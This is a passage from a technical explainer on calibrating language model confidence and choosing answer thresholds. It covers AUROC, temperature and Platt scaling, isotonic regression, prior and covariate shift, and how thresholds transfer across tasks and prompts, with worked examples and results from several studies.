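AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, so even the best rankings were weak. Calibration error was a poor predictor of ranking quality. For example, Qwen2.5-3B had one of the lowest calibration errors after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was only 0.554.

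Accuracy was also a poor guide to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, but its confidence was almost no help in finding the 10.8% it got wrong. Its error rate is less than one percentage point above a 10% risk budget, yet raising the threshold would mostly discard correct and wrong answers at similar rates. AUROC summarises the whole ranking, so there could still be a small group of unusually reliable answers at the top.

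With a somewhat better ranking, the fitted threshold lowered Qwen2.5-14B's risk on TruthfulQA from 21.5% to 14.2%. But the coverage and risk imply that the model was right on about 73% of the deferred questions, so a reviewer would mostly check answers that were already correct.

Stated confidence hardly depended on model size, and its median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks. Larger models had lower raw ECE mainly because their accuracy was closer to this high confidence.

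Ranking invariance applies to any model, but other models may have higher AUROCs than these. Meyer and colleagues, whose trivia test appeared in the first section, found AUROCs above 0.93 for stated confidence.

### When confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it

Some of the small models also had a problem that temperature scaling cannot fix. If a raw confidence is above 0.5, its logit is positive and stays positive when divided by $T$, so the calibrated confidence is also above 0.5. If every answer's raw confidence is above 0.5, the mean calibrated confidence $\bar{c}$ must be too.

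Because ECE averages absolute gaps, it cannot be smaller than the absolute gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. For a model with accuracy below 0.5,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \bar{c} - \mathrm{accuracy} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \mathrm{accuracy}.$$

As $T$ grows, every confidence approaches 0.5 and the ECE approaches this floor. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its floor is 0.276, and its measured ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. For Llama3.2-1B on the same questions, the floor is 0.252 and the measured ECE was 0.254.

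In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the upper limit of Shen's search. According to the abstract, all eight were within one percentage point of the floor, but the results table supports this for only five. The other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above the floor. The search limit may explain some of the difference, because at $T = 100$ a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.507, still slightly above 0.5.

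The shift $b$ in Platt scaling avoids this floor. With a slope $a$ close to zero and $b = \ln(0.224/0.776) = -1.24$, every answer from Qwen2.5-0.5B would get a confidence of about 0.224, which matches its accuracy. Platt scaling reduced this model's ECE to 0.060. But a nearly constant confidence is the uninformative forecast from the start of this section, and calibration can do little better when AUROC is near 0.5.

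The harm from the floor depends on the threshold. After temperature scaling with a very high $T$, every answer has a confidence just above 0.5. A preset threshold of 0.9 would correctly reject them all. A threshold of 0.5, which the cost rule gives when an error is twice as bad as a referral, would accept them all at a risk of about 78%.

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, by at most 0.02, although Shen writes that Platt scaling did better throughout.

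The floor applies only to the two-outcome formula, in which an answer is either right or wrong. Dividing a four-class classifier's logits by a very large $T$ makes its confidence approach 0.25 instead.

### How many thresholds are there?

A threshold cannot separate answers that have the same confidence, so the number of distinct confidence values, called the score's *resolution*, limits the number of useful thresholds. A strictly increasing map preserves resolution, but isotonic regression usually reduces it.

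*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) describes the standard algorithm. It sorts the answers from lowest to highest raw confidence and gives each correct answer a value of 1 and each wrong one a value of 0. Whenever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. On the ten invented answers, it reduces ten levels to four.

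| Raw confidence | Correct | New confidence | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 to 0.93 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 100% | 40% |

Isotonic regression can leave an operator unable to choose 50% or 70% coverage because it merges confidence levels. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Shen therefore used Platt scaling to set thresholds, even though the two methods had similar calibration errors.

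Losing levels is not necessarily bad. The algorithm merges only neighbours whose order was wrong in the calibration set, and Berta and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the AUROC on that set. On the ten answers, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.90. The merge also removes some poor thresholds, such as the old 0.93, which gave 40% coverage at a risk of 25%. With few calibration examples, though, neighbours can be in the wrong order by chance, and merging them discards a real difference.

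This is more likely when confidence is only weakly related to correctness. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, prove that isotonic regression produces fewer levels on average as noise increases. In their simulation with 100 observations, making the noise ten times larger reduced the number of levels from 46 to 13. Their proof is for continuous outcomes, such as the size of insurance claims, so it doesn't apply directly to right and wrong answers. But it may explain why so few levels remained in a study where most AUROCs were close to 0.5.

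Resolution can be low before anyone applies a calibration map. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine language models on three yes-or-no classification datasets. They excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset because too many responses were unreadable. Stated confidence ranked the cases well for the stronger models, but across the remaining 25 combinations it had only 1 to 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared the most common level.

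Such a large group can leave much of a risk budget unused. Suppose the top confidence level holds 30% of questions at a risk of 2%, and the next holds 58% at a risk of 8%. Accepting both gives a risk of about 6%, so an operator with a 5% budget must stop at 30% coverage and a risk of 2%. Accepting a random half of the second level would raise coverage to 59% and keep risk just under 5%, but the system would then treat questions with the same confidence differently.

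Asking for a more precise number, with three decimal places, made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tested. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell from 0.936 to 0.580. A random ranking would score above 0.6 on these datasets.

Token probabilities have many more possible values, but most of them were above 0.99, where rounding made them equal. Calibration helped here, even though it did not change the ranking, because Sun and colleagues chose thresholds from a fixed list of 200. Temperature scaling spread the crowded values out so that these thresholds could separate them. For GPT-4o-mini, the coverage available at a 5% risk rose from 0–5% to 63–75%, depending on the dataset. An operator who could set the threshold to any exact value would have had the same coverage without temperature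 scaling.

Sun and colleagues also asked each model ten narrower questions about every case and combined the answers with a formula fitted on labelled examples. This raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 but took ten times as many model calls. The ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Averaged over the full range of coverage, risk was lower with the single stated number in 12 combinations and with the combined score in 10. The extra levels therefore gave finer control over coverage but did not generally reduce errors.

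## Why can a threshold lose its meaning on a new task?

Calibration holds only relative to some population of inputs, so a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when that population changes (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*). An operator who uses a threshold of 0.9 on a new task keeps the same model and calibration map, but the threshold implied at least 90% accuracy only on the old population.

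### A change in base accuracy

Suppose a calibrated model is right on 75% of questions, and on a new task it is right on only 50%. Suppose also that scores have the same distribution as before among the correct answers, and the same distribution as before among the wrong ones. The only difference is that there are fewer correct answers and more wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

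$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{correct})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

The first factor on the right stays the same, so the odds at every score change in proportion to the base odds. Here the base odds fall from 3:1 to 1:1, so the odds at every score fall to a third of their previous value. A score of 0.9, which used to mean odds of 9:1, now means odds of 3:1, or a 75% chance of being correct.

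| Score, calibrated at 75% accuracy | Worth at 90% accuracy | Worth at 50% accuracy | Worth at 25% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

At 50% accuracy, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.964 to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct.

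The same arithmetic applies to all the answers above a threshold taken together. A threshold that gave a risk of 10% on the old task gives 25% on the new one. In the earlier example with confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 gave 20% coverage at a risk of 5%. If accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, coverage would drop to 14.7%, risk would rise to 13.6%, and AUROC would not change. An operator who monitored only coverage would see a modest drop while the risk nearly tripled.

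This is a case of *prior shift*, also called label shift. Moreo defines it as a change in the proportions of the classes while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Here the classes are "correct" and "wrong", but researchers usually study prior shift for classes such as "ill" and "healthy". Moreo's example is a classifier of lung X-rays during a pandemic, when more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray. Prior shift is typical of problems where one infers a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis.

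*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, which is calibrated on the original population, needs a correction when the class proportions change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found poor calibration and suboptimal decisions after such changes in tests on 30 medical image classification tasks.

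When a score estimates the probability of a disease, the formula applies directly to the share of patients who are ill. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, the formula applies instead to the share of answers that are right, which may hardly change with a new mix of classes. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that passes customer messages to a person when its model is less than 90% confident. One message in ten was a complaint when the bank chose the threshold, but after a service outage four in ten are. Suppose the model is right on 60% of complaints and 80% of other messages. Its accuracy then falls only from 78% to 72%. If the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers are each distributed as before, an answer with a score of 0.90 now has an 87% chance of being right.

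Iqbal and colleagues simulated such shifts by resampling the test sets of five public datasets. They compared classifiers trained on each task with *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of generating text. Jev, a commercial typed decision model, had ECEs of 0.095 on financial sentiment and 0.279 on hate speech before any shift. Under moderate shift, financial sentiment was the only dataset where Jev's calibration error and the risk at its threshold grew significantly more than a trained classifier's, by 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points respectively. They conclude that prevalence shift mattered less for the typed decision models than the calibration error they already had. Their simulation changed only the class frequencies, while a real outage would probably also change what customers write.

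### A change in the inputs behind a score

A score can also lose its meaning when the model is exactly as reliable as before on every individual input. Many different inputs receive the same score, and some of them are harder than others. The accuracy at a score is an average over those inputs:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = E\bigl[P(\text{correct} \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{score}(x) = s\bigr].$$

Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to both clearly worded questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and ambiguous ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. On the old task, two thirds of the questions with this score are clear, so the accuracy at 0.8 is (2 × 95% + 50%)/3 = 80%. If only one third are clear on the new task, the accuracy at 0.8 falls to (95% + 2 × 50%)/3 = 65%.

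This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs (also called covariates) changes but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) illustrates with a synthetic example how a calibration map fitted on the old inputs can differ from one fitted on labeled new inputs.

Covariate shift does not always change what a score means. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a score keeps its meaning if and only if the average in the formula stays the same at every score. In their example, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in the old population and on 0.5 in the new one. The score and the true probability both depend only on the distance from zero. The inputs −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 and have a true probability of 0.5, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability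 of 0.5 in either population. The raw score is miscalibrated by the same amount in both, so a calibration map fitted on the old population would still work on the new one.

If a score equalled the probability of being correct for every input, no covariate shift could make it miscalibrated, because all inputs with the same score would be equally reliable. Calibration only requires each score to match the average accuracy of the inputs that receive it. A model that gives every answer the same confidence is at the opposite extreme, and any change in its overall accuracy makes it miscalibrated. Language models that state the same confidence for a large share of their answers, like those Sun and colleagues tested, are closer to this extreme than is desirable.

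A threshold can also lose its meaning when the rule for correctness changes, which neither kind of shift covers. If a new grader accepts only an exact wording, the probability of a correct answer falls even for inputs the model has seen before. A new prompt can have a similar effect, because it can change both the answer and the confidence the model states. In these cases, no general formula converts an old confidence score into the probability of a correct answer on the new task.

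### Pooling several tasks

Fitting the calibration map on a mixture of many tasks may not avoid these problems, because confidence can be calibrated on the mixture without being calibrated on any of the individual tasks. Suppose that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 95% of the time on one task and 65% of the time on another. On an equal mixture of the two, they are right 80% of the time, so the confidence is calibrated there. An operator who uses the model only for the second task would expect 20 errors in every 100 such answers and get 35.

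If these are the only answers, the ECE is 0.15 on each task, but the pooled ECE is zero because underconfidence on one task cancels overconfidence on the other. With the same bins throughout, the pooled ECE can never be higher than the average of the separate tasks' ECEs, weighted by the number of answers in each task. The pooled result also depends on the mix of tasks. If three quarters of the answers came from the first task, the pooled accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 would be 87.5%, and the model would look underconfident.

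Jev's vendor describes the model as calibrated, but *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 on individual benchmarks. The error arose because Jev's average probability differed from each benchmark's base rate.

Shen's small models needed very different corrections on different tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A raw confidence of 0.90 would become 0.91 on the first task and 0.56 on the second. Shen fitted each temperature on 200 questions, so the values are somewhat noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

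Shen also measured how much calibration error increases when models and tasks share a temperature, using the 14 combinations of model and task in which temperature scaling had not reached its search limit. A single temperature for all 14 gave a mean ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each task, shared by all the models, reduced this only to 0.155, while using one for each combination reduced it to 0.072. Knowing the task was therefore of little use without also knowing the model.

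### Fitted thresholds can fail even when calibration holds

A fitted threshold can fail even when the confidence is still calibrated. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on two tasks and uses only two levels of confidence, 0.95 and 0.65. On task A, half of its answers have confidence 0.95 and half have 0.65. Accepting all of them gives an accuracy of 80%, so the lowest threshold that meets a 20% risk budget is 0.65.

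On task B, only 20% of the answers have a confidence of 0.95, and the other 80% have 0.65. The threshold from task A accepts all of them, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%, and its risk is 29%, well over the budget. A preset threshold of 0.80 accepts only the answers at 0.95, so its accuracy is 95% on both tasks, but its coverage falls from 50% on A to 20% on B.

Whether the fitted threshold stays within the budget depends on the mix of confidences above it. On task A, there were enough answers at 0.95 to offset the weaker ones at 0.65. The preset threshold doesn't depend on this offset, so it stays within the budget under any mix.

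A fitted threshold can also be too strict. On task B, the lowest threshold that meets the budget is 0.95. If the operator used that threshold on task A, the system would answer half of the questions when it could have answered all of them.

Another example task, C, has the same confidences as task A but lower accuracy. Answers at 0.95 are right 86% of the time, and answers at 0.65 are right 56% of the time.

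| Task | Share of answers at 0.95 | Calibrated? | Risk at the fitted threshold of 0.65 | Coverage at the preset threshold of 0.80 | Risk at the preset threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | yes | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 20% | yes | 29% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 50% | no | 29% | 50% | 14% |

The fitted threshold has the same risk on B and C, but for different reasons. An experiment that only reported a rise in risk from 20% to 29% could not distinguish them. To do so, it would also have to report the mean confidence of the accepted answers. For a risk budget $r$,

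$$\text{accuracy} - (1-r) = \bigl[\text{mean confidence} - (1-r)\bigr] + \bigl[\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr],$$

where all the averages are over the accepted answers. The first bracket measures the effect of the mix, and the second measures miscalibration. On task B, the mix accounts for the whole shortfall of 9 percentage points. On task C, miscalibration accounts for all of it.

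On task B, the operator could discover the problem before labelling anything, because the mean confidence of the accepted answers is 0.71, below the 0.80 required by the budget. On task C, the mean confidence is still 0.80, so the operator would need labels or further assumptions about the shift to discover the problem.

Shen tested whether thresholds fitted on science questions carried over to TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-14B made so few errors on the science questions that its threshold could accept nearly every answer and stay within a 20% error budget. On TruthfulQA, the same threshold accepted every answer after temperature scaling, so the risk equaled the model's overall error rate of 21.5%. However good the calibration, the risk would exceed the budget on any task where accuracy is below 80% and every score passes the threshold. The test therefore does not show whether a preset threshold of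 0.80 would have kept the risk within the budget. The different temperatures for the two tasks are better evidence that the meaning of a score changed.

Staying within budget on a new task also doesn't show that the model's confidence is well calibrated there. The new task may have more high-confidence answers, which can keep a fitted threshold within its budget even if the model is considerably overconfident.

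### Does confidence follow accuracy in language models?

A preset threshold would carry over well if a model lowered its confidence on tasks where it makes more errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models do this, in a preregistered study (they published their analysis plan in advance). Across six question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

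One of the sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the question almost the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model estimates the age at which the person will die and gives a probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. At one year, the hardest setting, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. At twenty years, the easiest, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability of being right rose by 82 percentage points between the two settings, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*, and people show it too.

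The hard-easy effect varied greatly between models. For each drop of 10 percentage points in the best achievable chance of success, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points in the five models marketed as reasoning models and 7.3 points in the six others. It grew by 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence barely responded to difficulty. Some of the better results may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated judge found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from them in about 71% of their responses. But it found such evidence in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a small effect of 1.8 points. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded all responses with any sign of memorised values.

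The table gives mean confidence and accuracy for two of the models on the study's four ordinary question-answering sets.

| Question set | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 93% | 85% | 99% | 85% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 79% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
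| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 86% | 36% | 98% | 97% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, which it mostly got wrong, than on the reading questions, which it mostly got right. A calibration map fitted on the reading questions would raise its confidence, but its confidence on the puzzles should be much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzles, but its confidence was highest on the trivia set, where its accuracy was lowest. The puzzle results come from only 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those with a usable response from every model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar problem in Sánchez's 2026 test.

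Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. The evenly spread example gives the same result without any psychological assumptions. Mean confidence in that example is 0.778 on correct answers and 0.667 on wrong ones. If accuracy falls from 75% to 50% and the scores within each group stay the same, mean confidence only falls from 0.750 to 0.722. If accuracy rises to 95%, mean confidence only rises to 0.772. A score that was perfectly calibrated on the original task is then 22 points overconfident on the harder task and 18 points underconfident on the easier one. A model's average overconfidence therefore depends on how difficult the test questions are, so one cannot measure it on one test and use that figure to correct confidence on every other task.

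*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger differences between tasks. The researchers asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence on MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often lack the knowledge to answer) and AIME (competition mathematics).

| Benchmark | Range of ECE across 12 models | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ECE |
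|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.6% to 14.2% | 91.3% | 3.5% |
| SimpleQA | 49.0% to 84.2% | 21.4% | 70.5% |
| AIME | 5.9% to 84.7% | 11.7% | 73.8% |

Someone who had tested GPT-4o only on MedQA would have had good reason to trust a threshold of 0.9. The AIME figures are less certain, with a margin of error of about 10 points for GPT-4o's ECE, but the difference between the tasks is much larger.

Wu and colleagues also measured what such confidence is worth to someone who uses it with a threshold. Their *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS) starts from the same scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points at a threshold of $t$. An answer with confidence $s$ passes every threshold up to $s$, so averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

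$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

An answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 if correct and −1.40 if wrong. At 0.99, a wrong answer scores −3.62. If the true probability of being correct is $p$, the expected score at confidence $s$ is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$, so a model cannot gain by misstating its confidence. Always abstaining scores zero, so a negative BAS means that, averaged over all thresholds, following the model's confidence is worse than never using its answers.

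All 12 models had a positive BAS on MedQA, between 0.39 and 0.76, and a negative one on SimpleQA. On AIME, scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-oss also scored 0.74 on MedQA but −0.66 on SimpleQA, so doing well on two tasks did not guarantee doing well on a third.

Fitting a new map on the task itself largely removed the calibration error. For five models, Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. ECE fell from 61–89% to 1.5–6.0%. They caution that the benefit depends on how well the labelled examples reflect the deployment setting. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was right on 8.9% of SimpleQA questions and 79.8% of MedQA questions, yet its accuracy and ECE imply that its mean confidence was at least 75% on the first and at least 69% on the second. A map that is accurate on SimpleQA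 has to turn most of these high scores into very low ones. If the same map were used on MedQA, a preset threshold of 0.5 would probably reject most of the answers, although about four in five are correct.

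## Do thresholds transfer when models answer questions?

According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that a question-answering model's raw confidence can be unreliable on questions from a new domain. They also trained a separate predictor of the model's errors, and it worked better when its training data included some questions from outside the original domain.

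Later tests differ in what they carry over to the new task. Some reuse a fitted threshold. Others reuse a calibration map and apply a preset threshold to its output, or apply a preset threshold directly to raw confidence. A fitted threshold can exceed its risk budget even when confidence is still calibrated, so its failure doesn't show that a preset threshold would also fail.

### From science questions to common misconceptions

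Shen took thresholds for a 20% risk budget from ARC-Challenge and reused them on TruthfulQA. The table gives the TruthfulQA results for the five models in this test. The calibrated columns use a separate temperature for each task.

| Model | Error rate on all questions | Coverage, raw | Risk, raw | Coverage, calibrated | Risk, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
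| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none |

With raw confidence, risk exceeded the budget by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. But four of the five thresholds accepted almost every answer, so risk was nearly the same as the model's overall error rate. These four results mainly show that TruthfulQA is harder than ARC. Qwen2.5-14B's excess of 1.3 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.7 points for 617 questions.

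The calibrated results used 200 labelled TruthfulQA questions to fit a new temperature, so only the threshold came from ARC. Refitting the temperature helped Gemma3-12B most. Its excess risk fell from 12.6 points to 0.9, a remainder that could be chance with about 215 accepted answers, but it lost almost two thirds of its coverage. Gemma3-4B stopped answering any questions. Its temperature rose from 3.24 on ARC to 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which lowers a raw confidence of 0.99 to 0.52.

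Llama3.1-8B still exceeded the budget by about 30 points. Shen attributes this to weak discrimination, which calibration cannot fix. Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.519, so probably no threshold could have given it both a 20% risk and useful coverage. But weak discrimination doesn't explain why the system answered 97.9% of the questions instead of deferring them.

The reason is probably that the threshold was a fitted one. Shen defines the threshold for a risk budget as the lowest one that keeps to the budget on labelled examples. Shen doesn't state that the transfer test used this definition, but the results rule out the two obvious alternatives:

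- **A threshold with a risk certificate**, meaning an upper bound on risk that holds with a stated probability. Only two of the five models had such a threshold on ARC.
- **A preset threshold of 0.80.** Every model's median raw confidence was at least 0.80 on both tasks, so this threshold would have accepted at least half of Gemma3-4B's raw answers, not 14.4%.

One can also work out roughly how low Llama's threshold was. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.507 and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.055, so its mean calibrated confidence was at most 0.562. Since 97.9% of its answers had a confidence of at least the threshold $\tau$,

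$$0.979\,\tau \le 0.562 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau \le 0.574.$$

Even with perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.574 only implies that at least 57.4% of the accepted answers are correct. A preset threshold of 0.80 would have accepted far fewer answers. If every raw confidence was above 0.5, at most 21% of the calibrated confidences could have reached 0.80, and the true share was probably much lower. Llama was nearly useless at this budget because of its weak discrimination, but the high risk came from a low fitted threshold.

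### From a harder test to an easier one

Moving a threshold from hard questions to easy ones has the opposite effect. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Their confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They picked the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose upper bound on risk, at 95% probability, was within a 10% budget.

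The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's coverage on ARC for different numbers of labelled ARC questions.

| Data used to fit the threshold | 0 labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reweighted to resemble ARC | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
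| MMLU-Pro and ARC pooled | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

Llama answered 28.8% of ARC questions with the threshold set on MMLU-Pro, and 70.4% with a threshold set on 500 labeled ARC questions. With only 25 labeled ARC questions, the system could not answer any questions, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 leave an upper bound of 11.3% on risk. Adding the MMLU-Pro questions to the 500 ARC questions reduced the share answered to 41.7%, probably because errors on the harder test made the threshold stricter than ARC required.

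Salem and colleagues report only coverage for this test. A threshold strict enough for MMLU-Pro probably kept risk low on ARC, but the coverage figures don't show whether it did.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B had no coverage on ARC when using the threshold setting from MMLU-Pro. The simplest explanation appears to be that no threshold met the 10% bound on MMLU-Pro, so there was none to transfer. Salem and colleagues report that both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong and had no coverage there either, though they conclude that the threshold was too strict for these models.

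They also report no coverage when moving from Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) to TriviaQA, and call the two tasks structurally incompatible. But coverage was also zero when they fitted the threshold on up to 500 TriviaQA labels without using Natural Questions. Something already prevented the system from answering on TriviaQA itself, so the result doesn't isolate a failure of transfer.

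### When hard questions become more common

A threshold can also fail on the same dataset if the share of hard questions grows. Salem and colleagues sorted ARC questions into easy, medium and hard groups by the model's confidence. They fitted a threshold on equal numbers from each group, then tested it on a mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. They repeated this 500 times with different random splits.

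Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of these trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 32% and Gemma-3-4B in 15%. Without the change in mix, the rates were between 9% and 11%. Even these rates are above the 5% that the bound allows, perhaps because the bound doesn't account for choosing among 100 candidate thresholds and because each test set adds sampling error.

The 47% figure can make the problem look bigger than it is. Qwen's mean risk rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. The mean was still within the budget, but so close to the limit that small random differences pushed nearly half of the trials over it.

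The questions were grouped by confidence alone, so taking more hard questions changed how often each confidence occurred, but not how often answers with that confidence were correct. The fitted threshold therefore became riskier even though each score still matched the same accuracy, as on task B in the previous section.

Salem and colleagues then used another model's confidence to decide which questions were hard, and the three models exceeded the budget in 31% to 39% of trials. Here the meaning of a score can change too, because a question may be hard for reasons that the tested model's confidence doesn't reflect. A threshold fitted for Qwen3-4B on easy questions gave a risk of 23.3% on hard ones.

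Fitting a separate threshold for each difficulty group reduced violations to 0% for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma when the model's own confidence defined the groups. When the other model's confidence defined them, the rates were 2% for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

The full method also uses broader groups when a narrow one has too few labels. On the original mix, it eliminated violations for Qwen but reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8%. A single threshold strict enough to give the same coverage protected the worst-affected group equally well, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

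### A new prompt

Changing the prompt can make the same threshold too lenient or too strict. Salem and colleagues fitted thresholds with a standard prompt and reused them with two others, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one in formal academic language. The questions still came from ARC, and the budget was still 10%.

| Model and prompt | Risk, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Risk, refitted | Coverage, refitted |
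|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 7.7% | 72.9% | 7.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formal | 9.9% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, standard | 7.3% | 52.1% | 7.3% | 52.1% |
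| Gemma-3-4B, reasoning | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, formal | 6.2% | 50.4% | 7.3% | 59.9% |

With the reasoning prompt, Qwen's risk nearly tripled and far exceeded the budget. The other five moves to a new prompt stayed within budget. The reasoning prompt reduced risk by about a third or more for Llama and Gemma. Coverage fell by 17 to 20 percentage points for all three models, so an operator who monitored only coverage could not have told which model had become riskier.

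Salem and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to the reasoning prompt, which they say spread the model's probability over more options and made the old threshold too lenient. But Qwen's high-confidence answers must also have become less reliable, because lower confidence alone would have made the old threshold accept fewer answers and should not have let through so many more errors.

Refitting the threshold brought Qwen's risk down to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36.0%. Refitting also depends on accurate labels. In a separate test with the standard prompt, randomly flipping 5% of the calibration labels reduced Qwen's average coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%. The flipped labels added apparent errors, which made the threshold stricter, so risk also fell, from 7.0% to 2.8%.

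### Fewer video frames

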